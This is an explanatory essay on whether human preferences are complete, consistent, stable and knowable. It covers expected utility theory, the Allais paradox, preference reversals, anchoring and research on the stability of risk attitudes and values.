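# Whether human values are stable, consistent or knowable, and what that means for acting rationally

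## What does it mean to have values and a utility function?

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices, from taking the bus to changing careers. In its standard version, a rational person has one consistent ranking of outcomes and acts on it, weighing each possible outcome by its probability when the result is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this account sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable, and concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. Economists use the same account both to predict what people will choose and to judge what would help them, where helping people means giving them outcomes they rank higher.

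Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about whether real people have such a ranking of preferences, whether it lasts, and whether anyone can find out what it is. This matters in practice because people can follow the advice to do what they most prefer only if they most prefer something and can tell what it is.

### Means and ends

People want most things for what those things lead to. A commuter wants a bus pass to get to work, wants to get to work to earn money, and wants the money to keep a flat near her mother. If asked why she wants to live near her mother, she may have no further reason to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) traces a similar chain for goodness: helping people is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure, and the chain eventually reaches something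 whose goodness derives from nothing else. The entry is about what is good, but what a person wants has the same structure. A person's values are the things at the ends of these chains, together with how much each matters relative to the others.

The "how much" is needed because hardly anyone has only one end. The philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of things good in themselves includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Anyone who cares about even two of these will at some point have to give up some of one for the other. Something can also be both a means and an end. For example, someone may want to be healthy both to keep her job and because she values health for its own sake.

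New information can change what people want as a means to an end without changing their values. If the bus company cancels the route, a commuter who wanted a bus pass to visit her mother stops wanting the pass but cares about her mother as much as before. Investors rank a company's shares differently once it settles a lawsuit, though they like high returns as much as they did. So a change in what someone wants is, by itself, weak evidence of a change in values.

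### Four conditions on preferences

A preference is a comparison between two options in which someone would rather have one than the other. People have preferences about many things they will never get to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook account of how economists model choice, gives the example of whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. It also stresses that the options need full descriptions. The question "Coffee or beer?" has no general answer, but a person can compare coffee with cereal at seven in the morning to beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. If the options were described only as "coffee" and "beer", someone who sensibly chose coffee in the first case and beer in the second would seem inconsistent.

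Decision theorists usually start from four conditions on preferences. One is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. A guest offered tea or coffee meets this condition by answering "tea", "coffee" or "either, I don't mind", but not by having no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes several kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. In some cases, the person has a ranking but has not yet worked it out. Other gaps could be resolved in more than one way, and nothing yet determines which. Some may never be resolved, as perhaps when a person has to compare the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

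Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If Yolanda's preferences are transitive and she prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries, then she prefers cherries to strawberries.

Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which one a person prefers. Suppose a man would rather eat at the Italian restaurant than the Thai one. His partner proposes tossing a coin to decide whether they stay home or go to whichever restaurant he names before the toss. He should still name the Italian one, since the chance of staying home is the same whichever he names.

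Continuity also concerns gambles. Given a best, a middle and a worst option, it holds when some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as attractive as getting the middle one for certain. So no outcome is so terrible that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Many people who object that they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

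Whether someone who breaks one of these conditions has reasoned badly is a separate dispute. The mathematics needs only that the conditions hold.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Someone whose preferences are complete and transitive can rank a handful of options from worst to best, with ties allowed. Any numbers can represent this ranking, provided better options get higher numbers and tied options get the same number. Because these numbers show only the order of the options, averaging them can't show which gamble the person prefers. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of prizes labelled 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of prizes labelled 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as a 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which puts the second gamble ahead even though nobody's preferences have changed.

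Independence and continuity remove this arbitrariness. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, taking up a suggestion that Frank Ramsey had made in 1926, considered a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Their theorem is that a person's preferences over these lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility and is indifferent when two lotteries tie. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

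EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

The function u is a utility function. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, where a > 0. The constant b sets the zero of the scale, and a sets the unit.

Suppose Maria has three possible jobs in view: a museum post she would love, a teaching post, and a call-centre job she dreads. Let the museum count as 1 and the call centre as 0. To place the teaching post, she considers a gamble that yields the museum with some probability and the call centre otherwise, and looks for the probability at which she would be indifferent between the gamble and teaching for certain. If that probability is 70%, then

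u(teaching) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That one answer settles many other comparisons. For example, she might have to choose between an 80% chance of teaching and a 60% chance of the museum, with the call centre as the alternative outcome in both gambles. The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the second has 0.6, so if she meets the four conditions, she chooses the second.

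If the call centre is instead set at 10 and the museum at 60, teaching moves to 45 and the ranking of gambles stays the same. On both scales, the gap between the call centre and teaching is seven-thirds the size of the gap between teaching and the museum. But teaching is 70% of the museum's number on one scale and 75% on the other, so it is meaningless to say that teaching is "70% as good as the museum". Temperature works the same way. The difference between 27°C and 29°C equals the difference between 41°C and 43°C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit, but whether something is "twice as hot" depends on the scale. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. A friend of Maria's could put teaching at 0.7 too, yet find all three jobs dreary.

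Real job offers rarely come with known odds. Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to acts whose results depend on how the world turns out. He showed that if a person's preferences among such acts meet a longer list of conditions, they determine both a probability function, which stands for her beliefs, and a utility function, which stands for her desires.

### Two readings of "utility"

On the modern reading, Maria doesn't prefer the museum because it has more utility; her preferences come first and the numbers summarise them. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes utility in this sense as "not pleasure or usefulness or anything substantive at all". Maximising it only requires that a person rank no available option above the one they choose, so selfless people can do it as well as selfish ones.

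In an older sense, utility is a quantity in the mind that causes choices. Jeremy Bentham thought of it in 1789 as a sensation with an intensity and a duration, and economists long agreed that people pursue pleasure and that differences in its amount influence what they do. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, so social scientists should restrict themselves to judgements of more and less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument made preference the basic notion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later reintroduced utility numbers that represent more than order, but they derived them from preferences between lotteries. The word "utility" stayed in use, which is probably why people still mix up the two meanings.

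The older reading has some merit, since something in people's heads does cause their choices. But it needs support from psychology rather than from the theorem, and psychology offers more than one candidate for the quantity. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), a paper about machines that would learn what people value, cites work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge on the difference between wanting a thing and liking it. According to that work, the two have distinct neural processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. If so, the process that drives a choice need not be the one that makes its result enjoyable, and Bentham's single quantity becomes two.

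In a parallel dispute about preferences, some economists hold that a preference is only a redescription of behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real mental states, which an observer infers much as physicists infer electrons. For example, explaining why Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino requires both his preference for coffee and his belief that the café has some and the office does not. Their main opponents, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics" in which two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists, for instance, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived.

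The ending of *Romeo and Juliet* is a problem for the view that preferences are just behaviour. Romeo takes poison because he falsely believes Juliet is dead, though he could still have eloped with her. If we inferred his preferences from his choice alone, we would have to conclude that he preferred death to eloping with her. A defender of the view can use a technical sense of "preference" in which that conclusion is true by definition. But economists also need to explain why investors buy a stock, and they do so by citing a preference for higher returns, which investors cannot simply choose.

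Most of the hard questions about values arise only if preferences are states of mind. If preferences are just behaviour, a person's preferences never have gaps, because she always does something, and there is nothing behind her behaviour for her to be wrong about.

Even then, a utility function contains less than a person's values do. Maria and her friend may both put teaching at 0.7, Maria because of the pupils and her friend because of the long summers. If a school cuts the holidays, her friend's number will fall but Maria's may not. Sotala gives an example from American property law, under which landowners traditionally controlled everything above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, it was unclear whether airlines had to pay for every field they crossed. A ranking that places unlimited ownership above limited ownership doesn't settle that question, because one also has to know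 why people cared about owning the air in the first place. (Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946.) A utility function also leaves out internal conflict. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but a single number for taking the drug doesn't record this conflict.

### Four claims that can fail separately

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, transitive and, in the words of *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, "known and fixed" before anyone chooses. These assumptions combine four separate claims about a person's values: that they exist as a definite set, with a fact of the matter about how much each counts; that they are consistent; that they last; and that the person or an observer can find out what they are. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, so refuting one does not refute the rest.

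Imagine a woman who cares about ancient monuments and wild species, but nothing about her determines how much one counts against the other. She has no preference between the pyramids and the panda. She isn't indifferent either, because if she were, adding a minor temple to the pyramids' side would make her prefer that side, and it doesn't. Her values are not fully definite, which has been true all her adult life, and she knows it. Still, the preferences she does have contain no cycle, and she could extend them to a complete ranking without contradiction. That is the standard most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, set for incomplete preferences.

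A person's preferences can be inconsistent even when each comparison is clear to her. The philosopher George Schumm described a shopper choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. When she compares any two boxes, she notices a difference in only one colour. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. So she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, and she may report these same preferences correctly every year.

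A person's values can also be definite, consistent and known to them, yet change over time. Suppose a man ranks adventure above security at twenty and security above adventure at forty-five, and could have stated his ranking accurately at both ages. Changing his ranking is not a logical error. If he has learned nothing new about what adventure or security leads to, then his values have changed, and not just his means of pursuing them.

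People can be wrong about their own values, even when those values are definite, consistent and stable. A man might sincerely say that his career comes first, yet for thirty years decline every job that would move him away from his brother, each time finding a new fault with the salary or the climate. If his brother really does matter more to him and always has, he is mistaken about what he values, and a friend might see it before he does. Romeo, by contrast, knows what he wants, but an observer who sees only the poison does not.

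These failures can look alike to an observer. Suppose that on Monday Maria picks teaching over a gamble, and on Tuesday she picks the same gamble over teaching, having learned nothing in between. She may have had no settled view and answered according to her mood. Her settled views may conflict, or they may have changed overnight, or she may have a steady ranking that she misread on one of the two days. An observer can't tell which from two answers, though a longer series helps. If she switches and doesn't switch back, her values have probably changed. If her choices among the same three options repeatedly form a cycle, that suggests real inconsistency. Answers with no clear pattern are harder to interpret, because they could come from someone with no view or from someone who has a view but poor access to it.

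## Do people's choices fit one consistent ranking?

### Choices that go in circles

A cycle in one person's repeated choices is the most direct evidence against a consistent ranking, and the psychologist Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered Harvard undergraduates pairs drawn from five gambles. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, gamble b an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on in equal steps to gamble e, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win.

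Tversky guessed that some people would ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but would notice the larger difference between a and e and take the better odds. Anyone who does both must break transitivity somewhere along the series. He screened 18 students for signs of this habit, kept eight, and had them choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. The first participant chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose a over e only three times.

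For six of the eight students, the options they chose most often in each pair formed cycles, and for five of those six the result was statistically significant on Tversky's test. One student described his rule accurately in an interview afterwards. Asked whether it could lead him in a circle, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky had picked people who seemed prone to cycles, so his result shows that cycles can occur but is limited evidence of how often they do. When he gave 36 other students a single session without screening, 13 showed the pattern he had screened for. Only six did when he doubled the gaps in probability between neighbouring gambles.

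A more basic doubt is whether majority choices are the right test of consistency. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. Over a term, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though each day she ranks the three places by distance, which can't produce a circular ranking.

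Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that each answer comes from some transitive ranking, which may differ from one answer to the next. This still limits what people can do. Suppose x beats y in 80% of someone's momentary rankings and y beats z in 70%. Both must hold together in at least 50% of them, and in each of those x also beats z. In general,

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

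Tversky's first participant chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time. He did so 15% of the time. But 20 answers per pair is a small sample, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that departures as large as his would arise by chance about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students broke limits of this kind by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. One student broke the limits significantly, in two of the three sets. The test can detect violations, since in simulations it caught about 77% of randomly chosen patterns that broke the limits.

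So there is much less evidence of cycles than Tversky's fame suggests. But the reanalysis preserves transitivity only by letting a person's ranking change between one question and the next. The professor had a reason to change her ranking, but a student comparing the same two gambles for the twelfth time has no obvious one, and he could pass the test even if none of his rankings lasted an hour. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also questioned the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking at random for each choice. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many individuals whose majority choices formed cycles of the kind he had predicted, which are hard to explain as random drift.

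### The Allais paradox

Violations of independence are easier to find. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Economists began treating it as experimental evidence against expected utility in the late 1970s, but according to Mongin (2017), Allais meant it as an argument about what is rational, because he thought sensible people could violate independence.

Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. The table gives the prizes, in millions of francs, for four options.

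| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

People first choose between A and B, then between C and D. Many take A because they don't want to give up a certain 100 million for a gamble that could leave them with nothing. Many of them also take D, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel about the same and 500 million is much more than 100 million.

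No utility function allows this pair of choices. Preferring A to B means

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides gives

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0),

and adding 0.89·u(0) to both sides gives

0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so anyone who prefers A to B has to prefer C to D, however much they value the extra 400 million. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they don't affect which option in a pair is better. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets.

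How often people choose A and D depends heavily on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". Their accepted manuscript, which counted 83 experiments, lists the individual results. In the basic version of John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, with imaginary prizes in the millions, 44% of 236 people chose A and D, and 7% made the opposite error of choosing B and C. When Conlisk spelled out the same gambles in steps, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. In a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller with small real prizes, 92% of students chose consistently.

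Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting the options as plain lists of prizes and odds, rather than in steps or as frequencies, makes the A–D pattern about 13 percentage points more likely. Using imaginary prizes adds about 10 points. The pattern is also more common when the prizes are larger and when the middle prize is close to the top one. Allais split the 11% ten to one between the top prize and nothing. When experimenters split it about evenly, the opposite pattern, B and C, is often more common, and in one such experiment 56% of participants chose it.

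The B–C pattern also violates independence, so a decline in the A–D pattern doesn't by itself show that people are consistent. A high rate of consistent answers can mislead too, because someone who tossed a coin for both questions would look consistent half the time. About half of the people in Conlisk's basic version were consistent, but coin-tossing can't explain their answers, because one inconsistent pattern was much more common than the other.

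But random error can look like a bias, and economists still disagree about how much of the evidence it explains. Their disagreement centers on the common-ratio effect, which is closely related to the paradox. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that 80% of their participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. This switch violates independence. But dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so an error of the same size can more easily reverse the choice. A person with a steady preference for the safer option might pick it 80% of the time in the first question and 60% in the second, without any bias.

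In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) got around this by having 900 people put values on the gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference of this kind. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that valuations have their own biases. They propose counting only the cases where the majority changes sides, because under the usual models noise can shrink a majority but can't reverse it. By that standard, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its opposite. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, which cover a wider range of prizes and odds, both figures are 10%.

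Echenique and Tserenjigmid explain that earlier researchers mostly tested the prizes and odds most likely to make people violate independence. That seems the best reading of the whole literature. People do violate independence for some gambles but rarely for many others, so a violation rate means little unless we know which gambles were tested. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) have since mapped both effects over many combinations of prizes and odds in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility fits.

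### Scoring ordinary people's consistency

Allais designed his questions to catch people being inconsistent. Giving people many ordinary choices and checking whether a single ranking could explain them all may give a fairer picture of everyday consistency. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one of the two with equal probability and paid out what was in it. The rate at which people could trade blue tokens for red ones changed at random from round to round.

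Suppose that in one round Anna can have up to 100 blue tokens, up to 50 red ones, or a mix, giving up two blue for each red. She picks 20 blue and 40 red. In another round she can have up to 50 blue, up to 100 red, or a mix, giving up two red for each blue, and she picks 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round she could have had the second mix plus 10 more red tokens, so she seems to prefer the first mix. In the second round she could have had the first mix plus 10 more blue tokens, so she seems to prefer the second. If she always prefers having more tokens of either color, no consistent ranking can produce both choices.

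The amount left over measures how serious the contradiction is. If both of Anna's budgets had been 20% smaller, neither would have been more than enough to buy the bundle she turned down, and the contradiction would have disappeared. Her score is therefore 0.8. Someone whose choices fit a single ranking exactly scores 1. The average in the Dutch panel was 0.881, which means that, on average, budgets would have had to be about 12% smaller to remove the contradictions.

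Scores varied considerably between people, and younger, richer and better-educated participants tended to score higher. Choi and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, and the association held after they controlled for several other differences between households. Consistent people may manage money better, but the survey can't rule out an unmeasured trait that causes both the higher score and the greater wealth.

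A score of 0.881 supports the idea that people have something like a ranking, but it supports the full theory less strongly than it seems to. Somebody who put every token in the blue account, whatever the rate, would score a perfect 1, even though this wastes money whenever red tokens are cheaper. The score also doesn't test independence, so people can score well and still violate independence when they answer Allais's questions. Finally, every round required the same kind of answer, and the most damaging results come from experiments that change the kind of answer people give.

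### Preference reversal

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment with pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Lichtenstein and Slovic first asked people to choose between two bets. The safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94. Later they showed the bets one at a time and asked for the lowest price at which the person would sell each.

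Suppose Ben chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then says he would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for $5. If these prices are honest, he is indifferent between the safe bet and $3.50, and between the long shot and $5. He prefers $5 to $3.50, so transitivity implies that he prefers the long shot to the safe bet, which contradicts his choice.

Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

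In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments designed to discredit the finding that people often choose a safe bet but put a higher price on a long shot. They had listed thirteen ways to explain it away, including that unpaid students answered carelessly and that participants were suspicious of psychologists. They paid one group according to its decisions, under rules that rewarded stating prices honestly, and paid another group a flat fee. In the flat-fee group, people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. In the group paid according to its decisions, the figure was 70%. When people chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 11–13% of the time.

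Most reversals of this kind don't seem to be failures of transitivity. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by adding a third option, a fixed sum of money between a person's prices for the two bets. If Ben prices the long shot at $5 but chooses a sure $4 over it, his price is too high by the standard of his own choices, and his preferences needn't contain a cycle. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals they examined, and true cycles for about a tenth. They argued that asking people for an answer in dollars draws their attention to the dollar prize, while asking them to choose draws it to the odds.

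Ben's choices may fit one ranking and the prices he gives may fit another. An experimenter who tested transitivity using only his choices or only his prices would then call him consistent.

### Prices from arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products worth about $70 on average, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 among those in the bottom fifth.

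Students nevertheless agreed about which of two similar products was better. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and almost everyone valued the better wine above the ordinary one. In another experiment, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, after first considering a payment of either 10 or 50 cents. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 50% more than those who had considered 10. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, so either group, seen on its own, would have seemed to know exactly how much avoiding the noise was worth to them.

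Later experiments found weaker effects, so an irrelevant number probably does shift what people will pay, but rarely triples it. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random numbers had little or no influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods or for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found an effect about half the original size and not statistically distinguishable from zero. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides put the average correlation between the anchor and the price at roughly 0.3, which is moderate and at the low end of what Ariely and his co-authors found across products.

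### Constructed, discovered or miscalculated?

Slovic generalized from these experiments in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. He argued that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question makes prominent, so different questions produce different preferences. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether Ben's choice or his price reveals what he really wants.

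Plott, whose own experiments had confirmed the reversals, proposed a rival account in 1996. He held that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them through practice, feedback and real incentives. In his view, people first react to an unfamiliar task impulsively, and their choices become more stable as they learn what the options mean for them. Most experiments on reversals and anchors test people who are still at the first stage.

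Plott's account predicts that inconsistency will shrink with experience, and often it does. Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren asked people Allais's questions before and after exposing them to arbitrage, in which a trader profits from a person's inconsistent choices. According to figures from Blavatskyy and colleagues, consistent answers rose from 26% to 48%, but they also rose from 33% to 54% in a group that only heard about the arbitrage. People may have been discovering what they wanted, or learning which answers avoid trouble. Both final rates were still close to the 50% that coin-tossing would give.

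People can also learn to be consistent without learning what they already preferred. In the noise experiment by Ariely and his co-authors, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' prices didn't converge over repeated rounds. Each group became used to its own prices. If practice had been uncovering an existing preference, the gap should have closed.

Ryan Oprea offered a third explanation in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He asked people to value ordinary lotteries and also "mirrors", which look like lotteries but contain no risk. If ten of 100 boxes hold $25 each and the rest are empty, the lottery pays the contents of one box chosen at random, while the mirror pays the average of all the boxes. The mirror is therefore worth exactly $2.50, whatever a person's taste for risk. Participants still overvalued mirrors with few winning boxes and undervalued those with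 many, much as they did with lotteries. Oprea concluded that a large part of what economists call risk preference is a response to the difficulty of working out what an option is worth.

In a published comment, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues pointed out that about three-quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who made no mistakes typically valued the mirrors correctly and still showed the familiar pattern for lotteries. Many of the others may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. This weakens Oprea's strongest conclusion, but miscalculation remains a plausible cause of some Allais choices, which become rarer when the problem is split into Conlisk's steps, with part of the arithmetic already done.

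These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different kinds of preference. In the 2003 experiment, the random number changed how much people would pay for the keyboard, but nearly everyone still knew it was better than the trackball. People seem to have firm preferences when one option is plainly better, and much looser ones about how much of one good thing to give up for a different kind of good thing. If so, the part of people's values that is most often constructed is how much they value one thing relative to another, and a utility function needs that information to evaluate gambles.

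### Letting people correct themselves

We can test whether a violation is a mistake by showing it to the person who made it, though this is only one way to find out. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory includes a form of independence, chose A and D when he first answered Allais's questions. After laying the questions out as a table of tickets, he decided that his second choice was a mistake and switched to C. One of Tversky's students, who had been choosing between college applicants, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" when he saw the cycles in his choices. But when Tversky explained the rule behind them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

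In an experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) described six rules from decision theory in general terms, including transitivity and independence, and gave people a financial incentive to say which ones they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the participant had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let the participant change the choice, withdraw the endorsement or leave both alone.

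Sixty per cent of participants endorsed all six rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also included control rules that no theory of rationality recommends, and about 35% of participants endorsed at least one of those, so some of the support for the genuine rules was probably mere agreeableness. Still, 39% endorsed every genuine rule and no control rule. Many participants then revised their choices to fit the rules. In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most of the violations in their sample had been mistakes. In the published abstract, they say more cautiously that "many individuals" want to follow the rules and revise their choices accordingly.

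For those people, the original choice is poor evidence of what they want, and an economist who built a theory of preference on it would be modelling a mistake. But the method is biased towards this result. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the experiments in this area all involve some "education" or "preaching". People who have just endorsed a rule in the abstract may also change a choice to avoid looking inconsistent. *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (Slovic and Tversky, 1974) describes students who read an argument for independence alongside one for Allais's side. Most of those who had broken the rule stood by their choices.

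Revising the choices also doesn't reveal a ranking the person already had. Someone who has chosen A and D can obey independence by switching to A and C, as Savage did, or to B and D. Independence rules out choosing A and D together but doesn't determine which choice to change. If the change a person makes depends on which question the experimenter shows again first, the revised preferences are as much a product of how the questions were asked as the original ones were.

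## Do a person's values stay the same over time?

### Three meanings of "stable"

Suppose three sisters rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 7. At twenty, Ruth gives it a 2, Nora a 3 and Edith a 4. At fifty, Ruth gives it a 4, Nora a 5 and Edith a 6. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their places relative to one another on a measure over time. The sisters have perfect rank-order stability, because Edith still rates tradition highest and Ruth lowest. But each sister values tradition more than she did at twenty, and the average rating has risen by two points.

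Researchers usually express rank-order stability as a correlation between earlier and later scores. The correlation is 1 if later scores follow exactly from earlier ones, as the sisters' do, and 0 if earlier scores don't help predict later ones. The average can also hide change. If Ruth and Edith had swapped ratings and Nora had kept hers, the average would have stayed at 3. So neither high rank-order stability nor a flat average shows that any one person's values have lasted.

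### Noise and change in attitudes to risk

Willingness to take risks is a useful test case because researchers have measured it many times and in many ways. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 33 long-running surveys, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people say how willing they are to take risks. For others, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. In behavioural tasks, they might choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon.

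Bagaïni and colleagues separated random error from real change by modelling how the correlation between two measurements falls as the time between them grows. Random error lowers the correlation even over short gaps, while real change lowers it further over longer ones. Their estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for self-described risk-taking, 0.60 for its reported frequency and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

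Correlations fell substantially over longer gaps, especially for the two kinds of self-report. Self-described risk-taking was most stable in middle age. Correlations for the tasks fell less and showed no clear age pattern, perhaps because the tasks contained so little signal to begin with.

A reliability of 0.25 doesn't mean that people's attitudes to risk keep changing. Imagine that everyone's attitude is permanently fixed, but that three-quarters of the variation in task scores comes from lapses of attention, misread questions and lucky guesses. Two sessions would then correlate at only 0.25, although nobody had changed. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, give the standard correction for two noisy measures:

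true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Here the correction gives 0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.25) = 1, as it should. Experimenters can also reduce the noise by repeating a task many times and averaging the answers.

But noise doesn't explain why different measures disagree. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Correcting a correlation of 0.1 between a self-description and a task for noise only raises it to 0.1 / √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.26. People who call themselves risk-takers are therefore often not the people who choose risky lotteries. One reason is that the measures are also affected by other things, such as skill with numbers in the lottery tasks, or addiction and opportunity in the frequency questions (only people with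 access to a car can drive dangerously). There may also be no single attitude to risk for all these measures to detect. If so, we have to specify which risk preference we mean before we can say whether it has lasted.

### Basic values in adulthood

Most long-running studies of values use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle according to how compatible they are. Conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) lie opposite openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism). Self-transcendence (caring for other people and for nature) lies opposite self-enhancement (achievement and power). In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate terms from −1, for "opposed to my values", to 7, for "of supreme importance".

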